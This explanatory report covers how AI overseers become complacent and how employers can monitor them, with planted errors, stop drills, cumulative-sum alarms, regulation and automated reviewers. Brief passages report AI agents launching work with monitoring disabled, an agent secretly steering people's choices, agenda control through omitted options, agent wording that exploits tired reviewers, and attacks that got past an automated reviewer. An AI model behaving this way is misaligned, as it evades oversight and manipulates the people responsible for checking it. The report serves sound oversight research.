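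The payment people would accept to give up AI would be a convenient measure of that reluctance. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and randomly assigned them to do so for two weeks or for one day. Of those in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 81% fully complied, and their working hours did not clearly change. Stopping seems to have caused these people little difficulty, although hours worked don't show how much they got done. Like METR's experiment, the trial left out the most dependent people, who would have wanted more than $40. A survey that asked overseers every few months what payment they would accept for a week without AI would include such people.

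### When the service goes down

Outages take the AI away from everyone, including people who wouldn't volunteer for a study. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched records of AI outages with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain that shows when traders release new trading programs and when those programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to about 67% of normal. It was 82% one day later, 66% two days later and 123% three days later.

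Programs already running kept trading at the normal rate, and the same traders released other kinds of program as usual, so it is unlikely that the outages just happened to fall on quiet days. An estimated quarter of the missing releases had reappeared by the fourth day, though the margins of error are wide. The blockchain doesn't record who uses AI or who switched to another provider, so the drop among people who relied on the affected service was probably larger than a third.

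If people were becoming more dependent, later outages should do more damage per hour. Wu compared outages from January to October 2025 with those in the same months of 2026 and could not tell whether the drop on the day of an outage had changed. That is mild evidence against a rapid increase in dependence, but the estimates are imprecise and many of the traders in 2026 were new.

Wu describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI for several months kept up their faster pace even during outages, apparently because they had learned from the AI.

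An outage shows what people lose when an AI stops, but nobody has to decide to stop it. Most outages are also short enough that people can wait them out. Longer interruptions are rarer but more informative, because people have to find another way to work. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies one such interruption, Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, by following software developers from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it.

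### What people report and what logs show

An employer could ask overseers how carefully they check, and there is some evidence about when to believe such answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 37 people said at the end that they had not used the AI, and the chat logs confirmed that 31 of them had sent it no messages. But two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it much less than the comparison group, while logs showed no clear difference. The logs covered only ChatGPT and only the people who chose to share them, so some may really have cut down on other assistants. METR also warns that programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, and in its first study AI made them 19% slower.

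People seem to be better at saying whether they have just done a particular thing than at estimating how much they did over several weeks. None of these studies asked about checking, where overseers also have a reason to appear diligent. It would be safer to ask the clerk "Did you open this invoice?" straight after each approval and compare the answers with the log. If the clerk says yes 90% of the time in both January and June, but the log shows that the clerk opened 85% of the approved invoices in January and 50% in June, a survey alone would miss the decline.

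### From dependence to a decision to stop

No one in these studies had to decide whether to stop a faulty AI. The Polish doctors had no AI to overrule on the days the study measured, and METR's programmers were avoiding work without AI, not ignoring its mistakes. The link between dependence and intervention is therefore mostly an inference, though a reasonable one where stopping the AI is a burden. Losing skill could also make people more willing to intervene. For example, a clerk who knows they can no longer judge an invoice might stop the agent early and call for help.

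Confidence is the least studied of the three losses. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent than the comparison group two weeks after the trial ended, though not on the day it ended. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the questions were about life in general. The result suggests that some confidence returns when people do things for themselves, but it doesn't suggest that they would then be quicker to overrule an AI.

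An experiment could measure both dependence and willingness by changing the cost of stopping. Researchers would give clerks a batch of invoices to check without the agent and ask them to predict their scores. On another day they would plant a serious fault in the agent and ask each clerk to estimate the chance that something was wrong. Half the clerks, chosen at random, would hear that a relief team was ready to make the day's payments by hand. The others would have to make the payments themselves. The researchers would step in as soon as a clerk pressed stop, so that no office lost a day's work, and repeat everything after six months. These invented results show how the three losses would differ:

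| | Score without the agent | Score the clerk predicts | Estimated chance of a fault | Stop with a relief team | Stop without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 85% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| After losing skill | 65% | 65% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| After losing confidence | 85% | 65% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| After losing the fallback | 85% | 85% | 70% | 80% | 50% |

If clerks stopped the agent less often even with a relief team ready, while their scores and estimates stayed the same, dependence would not be the explanation, and habituation or fear of blame would be more likely. The experiment would have to be large, because clerks who learn that one such emergency was a test will be suspicious of the next. With one fault per clerk at each stage, it would take about 300 clerks to detect that the gap between the two groups had grown from 10 points to 30.

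## Proposals for monitoring overseers over time

An employer that wants to know whether its overseers are changing must measure them repeatedly and decide in advance what result will count as a warning. Researchers and regulators have proposed many measures for this, but apparently nobody has published a long trial of a complete scheme on people who oversee AI.

### What an employer could track

Mitchell and colleagues list most of the measures in this table. The last comes from work on companies that use AI agents to develop new AI.

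| Measure | What a change could reveal | What else could cause it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Overseers object less than they did | A better agent, or more routine cases sent for review | Decisions, and the agent's error rate from audits |
| Review time compared with complexity | Overseers skim difficult cases | Practice, a clearer display, a window left open | Opening and decision times, and a score for complexity |
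| Requests for information as stakes rise | Overseers no longer look harder at big decisions | The agent supplies more evidence itself, or people click for show | A log of documents opened, and the value at risk |
| Planted errors | Overseers catch fewer known faults | Harder faults, or faults that people recognize as tests | A stock of graded faults and a safe way to insert them |
| Audits of past decisions | More real errors get through | A worse agent, or stricter auditors | A random sample and an independent reviewer |
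| The agent's style as overseers tire | The agent's wording encourages or exploits fatigue | A new model version, or different tasks late in the day | The agent's text and some sign of fatigue |
| Time from a warning to a stop | Overseers hesitate | More warnings, fewer staff, harder cases | Times of the warning, the start of review and the stop |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a falling rate of disagreement points to growing acquiescence, but the rate also falls when the agent improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But when errors are rare, a careful reviewer may also go a long time without an override. If an agent gets 1% of payments wrong and a clerk catches 80% of those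 errors and stops nothing else, there is a 67% chance that the clerk will stop none of the next 50 payments. That chance falls to about 5% over 370 payments, so it would take roughly that many without an override to suggest that the clerk is not checking carefully.

Review time is more informative when an employer compares easy cases with hard ones. Suppose a clerk spends 20 seconds on a one-line invoice in January and 80 seconds on a ten-line one. Practice might halve both times, to 10 and 40 seconds, while a clerk who has started skimming might spend 10 seconds on either.

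A similar comparison works for requests for information. Suppose the clerk opens the invoice for 90% of payments above £10,000 and 50% of smaller ones. If those figures become 90% and 20%, the clerk may be sensibly saving effort on small payments. If they become 30% and 20%, the clerk now checks large payments only slightly more often than small ones.

Results from tracking the agent's style would be the hardest to interpret. If the agent's summaries get shorter during the afternoon while clerks approve more payments, the agent may be adapting to tired clerks. But the shorter summaries may also be making the clerks careless, or the firm may leave its simplest payments until last. Showing a plain description for a random share of payments, as in the proposed test of a sycophantic agent, would help show whether the agent's wording caused the extra approvals.

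In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. An employer should record both the time people are given and the time they take, to tell whether faster decisions reflect a change in the job or in the person. The range of decisions matters because a clerk could keep overriding 2% of an AI agent's payments while the agent also took over choosing suppliers and negotiating prices.

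Boudreaux also describes "agenda control", in which the AI determines which options people see. If an agent shortlists three suppliers and leaves out the best one, a clerk can choose freely among the three and has nothing to override. An auditor would have to compare the shortlist with the full list to notice the omission. Boudreaux's team is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect people's control over decisions.

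Asking overseers how well they are doing is a poor substitute for monitoring them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

### Testing people who sit behind an automated monitor

At AI companies, people often see an agent's work only after another AI has filtered it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a code change, and reporting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They found no published test of this kind on the human reviewers at these companies.

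The combined catch rate of the monitor and reviewers matters most to the public, but it can hide a decline in the reviewers' performance. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitor catches 90 and the reviewers catch 5 of the other 10, so 5% get through. A year later, a better monitor catches 96 and the reviewers catch 1 of the other 4. Only 3% now get through, although the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. The reviewers may also be getting harder flaws than before, so the company should test the reviewers separately with flaws of constant difficulty.

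According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewers would rarely see flaws planted at random, so a company in that position would have to plant flaws among the 50 that people review.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to the warning, from the warning to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run was not stopped for another 2.5 hours. Of the three intervals, the time from review to remedy comes closest to measuring willingness to intervene, although a reviewer may spend it working out what happened or looking for someone with the authority to act.

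Another proposal is to plant flawed recommendations among those an AI makes on major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and count how many the responsible people reject. The proposal cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly assigned to favor. But a company makes few decisions of this size, so it would take years to see a trend in any one executive.

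### Building a scheme

Suppose an office has ten clerks, each reviewing 2,000 of an AI agent's payments a month. The office could build a monitoring scheme in five steps.

To set a baseline, the office should ideally test each clerk on a batch of invoices before the agent arrives, because people can defer to an AI from their first week with it. The office then records all the chosen measures for the first eight weeks of use. If it plants an error in 2% of payments, each clerk will see about 74 planted errors in that time. A miss rate of 20% measured on 74 errors has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

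For a small random sample of payments, the software could hide the agent's recommendation until the clerk has written down "approve" or "stop". Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it mainly to make people think for themselves, but it can also measure deference. If a clerk writes "stop" for a payment with a planted error and then approves it after seeing the agent's recommendation, the clerk noticed the error and deferred to the agent. A rise in such reversals from 5% to 25% would be good evidence of growing deference. The sample has to stay small because clerks who must commit to an answer every time will probably check more carefully than usual.

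Unless the records are split by person, task and model version, a change of staff or a software update can look like a change in the clerks' behaviour. But splitting them leaves few events in each group. Ten clerks, four kinds of payment and two model versions make 80 groups, so 400 planted errors a month gives each group only about five. It is better to run the alarm for each clerk and use the finer groups to look for a cause afterwards.

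In one proposal, the office plants graded errors from a fixed set at a steady rate, mixed with payments it knows to be correct. It keeps using the same set when it changes the agent, and it periodically checks that clerks can't spot the tests.

One proposal is to hold **stop drills**, in which the office shows overseers evidence of a serious fault and times how long they take to stop the agent safely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends logging these drills and checking that people can stop the system before the harm becomes too great to undo.

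The office needs both announced and unannounced drills. In an announced drill, someone tells the clerk to stop the agent, which tests whether the button works and whether the clerk knows how to use it. In an unannounced drill, the clerk sees only the evidence and has to decide whether to stop the agent. If the announced drill takes 40 seconds and the unannounced one takes 12 minutes, the clerk spent most of the extra time noticing the problem, understanding it or hesitating. Asking the clerk to mark a suspected fault before stopping the agent would let the office measure the hesitation separately.

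Drills should include restarting the agent. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops and let the process run because interrupting it is costly and restarting it is slow. Practice could make the restart quicker and less daunting. Bengio and colleagues describe milder options than a full shutdown, such as slowing an agent down, pausing it or isolating it. An overseer who won't shut an agent down on suspicion alone may be willing to pause it.

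The office should run unannounced drills on a copy of the system or with payments held back, and tell the clerk as soon as the drill ends. It should also promise in writing not to punish anyone for stopping the real agent by mistake. Without that promise, clerks who suspect a drill may wait to see whether the emergency is real. One drill per clerk every three months gives only 40 results a year, enough to find a broken button or a confusing procedure but too few to detect a gradual change in one person.

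The office needs a rule for raising an alarm when a clerk has missed more planted errors than bad luck can plausibly explain. A cumulative sum, a standard method in factory quality control, provides one by keeping a running total.

### How the alarm works

Suppose a clerk's miss rate at baseline is 20% and the office wants to know if it doubles to 40%. The total starts at zero and changes after every planted error:

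after a miss: add ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.69

after a catch: subtract ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or 0.29

A miss is twice as likely at the higher miss rate as at the lower one, and a catch is three quarters as likely. Taking the natural logarithm of these ratios, each miss adds 0.69 to the total and each catch subtracts 0.29, but the total never drops below zero. The alarm sounds when the total rises above 3. Starting from zero, four misses in a row bring it to 2.77, and a fifth sets off the alarm by bringing it to 3.47.

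The misses don't have to be consecutive to set off the alarm. If a clerk's results are miss, miss, catch, miss, catch, miss, miss, miss, the total goes 0.69, 1.39, 1.10, 1.79, 1.50, 2.20, 2.89, 3.58, and the alarm sounds at the last miss.

The floor at zero prevents a good record from hiding a later decline. Without it, a clerk who caught 100 errors in a row would have a total of about −29, and the total would still be below zero if the clerk then missed 41 in a row.

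Raising the alarm level produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. These are approximate averages for a clerk who sees 40 planted errors a month:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms if the miss rate stays at 20% | Time to detect a rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 errors (2 months) | 14 errors (11 days) |
| 3 | 270 errors (7 months) | 23 errors (2½ weeks) |
| 4 | 800 errors (20 months) | 32 errors (3½ weeks) |

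A level of 3 looks reasonable for one clerk, but with ten clerks the office would get a false alarm about every three weeks, and managers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Raising the level to 4 would reduce this to about one every two months but delay detection by another week. The right level also depends on how the office responds to an alarm, because a false alarm does little harm if it only prompts a conversation but much more if it takes a clerk off the job.

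These averages are accurate only if the baseline is correct and each result is independent. With a baseline of only 74 errors, a clerk whose true miss rate was always 25% could easily be measured at 20%. False alarms at level 3 would then come roughly every 100 errors instead of every 270. Results may also not be independent, since a clerk with a bad cold may miss several errors in one day.

The alarm is designed to detect a large change. If the miss rate rose only to 30%, the alarm would sound after about 55 planted errors. A gradual rise would take even longer to detect, because its first months would look like ordinary variation.

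An alarm shows that a clerk is missing more planted errors, but not why. The office would next check whether the clerk was also stopping fewer correct payments, opening fewer invoices, or reversing more "stop" judgments after seeing the agent's view. Each would suggest a different remedy.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring overseers who remain willing to intervene. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and safely halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page).

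These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers use these powers, or whether they use them less over time. If a provider supplies a working stop button and a clear warning about automation bias, an office would not breach the article just because nobody there had pressed the button for three years. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the Act also doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if a stop comes too late or is a mistake. An employer has to settle these questions before it can learn much from a stop drill, because a clerk who is unsure of their authority to stop the agent is likely to hesitate.

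The duty on awareness would be hard to enforce even after it takes effect. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that automation bias is difficult to prove because nobody can establish the right answer for many decisions. Planted errors would avoid that problem, since whoever plants them knows the right answer, but showing that bias caused the misses would still require a comparison with people working without the AI. The paper's abstract also criticizes the Act for focusing on providers, when both the system's design and the setting where people use it can cause the bias. For example, a provider can do little if an employer doubles each overseer's caseload.

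The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further than the law by recommending a "forced error mode" that tests whether users trust a system too much. The guideline is not binding, and it refers readers to a European technical standard on human oversight that was still in development.

British data protection law gives employers a different reason to monitor overseers. It restricts significant decisions made solely by a machine, and a decision can count as solely automated even if a person formally approved it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator ICO, gives the example of a hiring manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of every candidate a system has marked red. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator said that regular monitoring reports should flag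 reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they really assessed its output.

That is the closest any of these rules comes to measurement over time, but it is guidance and sets no threshold for how much agreement is too much. Under the regulator's audit toolkit, ICO's *Human review*, organisations should also log each override with its reasons and give reviewers a manageable caseload. The toolkit lists as optional "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

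Other fields have binding tests of human performance. Pistillo and colleagues note that US medical laboratories must process samples whose correct results they don't know in advance, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. They want a US government body to develop a reporting standard for AI companies that would include tests with planted flaws. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override a system and regular practice without it.

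### Objections to monitoring overseers

The scheme is a form of workplace surveillance, and reporting only team results would not work because the alarm needs data on each clerk. One compromise is to let each clerk see their own total while managers see only how many alarms the office has had. Someone outside the clerks' line of management could hold the individual records, offer help after an alarm, and delete the records after a year. Clerks would still be watched as they work, so the case for the scheme is much stronger where a missed error could injure someone than where it would cost £20.

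The employer should not set a target for overrides, because targets could also make oversight worse. Suppose a manager decides that a good clerk should override 5% of payments, but the agent gets only 1% wrong. Among 2,000 payments there are 20 errors, and the clerk catches 16. To reach the target of 100 overrides, the clerk has to stop 84 correct payments. A clerk could meet a target for review time by leaving a window open. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean oversight is good, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

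Small teams have too few events for most of these monitoring methods. An office that reviews 100 actions a month and plants errors in 2% of them would need about a year to detect a doubling of the miss rate. It could plant errors more often, but staff would then see an unrealistic number of them. A separate batch of ten planted errors each month would reduce the delay to about ten weeks, though staff would know they were being tested. Several small offices with similar work could also pool their results, which would show whether the miss rate was changing across the group but could hide worsening performance in one office.

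Many employers will start monitoring only after a decline has begun. If clerks already miss 40% of planted errors when the baseline is recorded, the alarm will go off only if they get worse than that. An employer can avoid this by basing the baseline on how much harm missed errors would do, or on test results from careful people who have never used the agent.

If old records survive, the employer could also show clerks some of last year's cases again. The cases would need to include errors the clerks missed as well as errors they caught. With only caught errors, the clerks would probably do worse the second time even if they hadn't changed, because some of the original catches were lucky.

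### What to do when the alarm sounds

Researchers and companies disagree about the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues want to restore human scrutiny through breaks, changes of task and retraining. They also propose that people review related actions in batches, practise regularly without the AI, and work without output targets that penalise careful checking.

Giving overseers less competing work could restore much of their attention, since people in the flight simulation were good at catching failures when they had no other tasks. But training and instructions have a poor record against automation bias, and Yan's participants who got fewer prompts still let most overreaching actions through.

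Anthropic takes the opposite approach and moves routine checks to the automated reviewer, which blocked far more dangerous commands than people did in its test. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose between the two methods and may have chosen differently for riskier tasks.

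In the test, adding human review to the automated reviewer would have helped very little, because people blocked only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. A tired person approving the same prompts is therefore a poor backup for the automated reviewer, possibly because both tend to miss the same commands.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* supports a similar division of labor. A responsible person would decide in advance which reversible actions the agent may take, and people would check a sample afterwards. The paper argues that this catches more problems than approving every action at high volume, but it infers this from earlier research on complacency and doesn't test it. People would remain in charge of decisions that are hard to undo, changes to the rules, and halting the system. Anthropic likewise still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes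 to live systems.

The main objection to automated review is that AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they check. Pistillo and colleagues warn of this and cite cases in which agents launched work with monitoring disabled. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated reviewer with artificial cases, the reviewer missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they show that some dangerous actions would still get through.

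Anthropic's system returns to manual approval after the automated reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. As in Bainbridge's irony, the user then has to take over just when something unusual is happening, after a long period with little practice at judging commands.

The disagreement partly depends on whether people need routine checks to stay good at larger decisions. If they do, automating those checks will slowly weaken their judgment. Otherwise, freeing them from hundreds of harmless prompts should leave them more attention for the decisions that matter. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they can take larger decisions seriously while barely reading small ones. It doesn't show that they would still judge plans well after a year without permission prompts.

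Automated review seems better for frequent actions that are easy to reverse, because its measured catch rate is so much higher. The case for restoring human scrutiny is stronger for rare or irreversible actions, where a shared blind spot would do the most harm. The employer still has to keep testing its people, which is harder once automation leaves them fewer decisions to make. A clerk who once saw 40 planted errors a month might now make only 20 large decisions a month. Even if the office planted a flaw in one decision in ten, the clerk would see only two a month, and the alarm would take about a year to detect a doubling of the miss rate.

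An employer with several teams could test both remedies by randomly assigning each team whose alarm sounds either to rotation, breaks and fewer prompts, or to an automated reviewer for routine actions. Six months later, it would compare how many planted errors got through in routine work and how many flawed plans each team approved. If the teams with the automated reviewer let fewer routine errors through but approved more flawed plans, the routine checks had been giving them practice that helped them judge plans.
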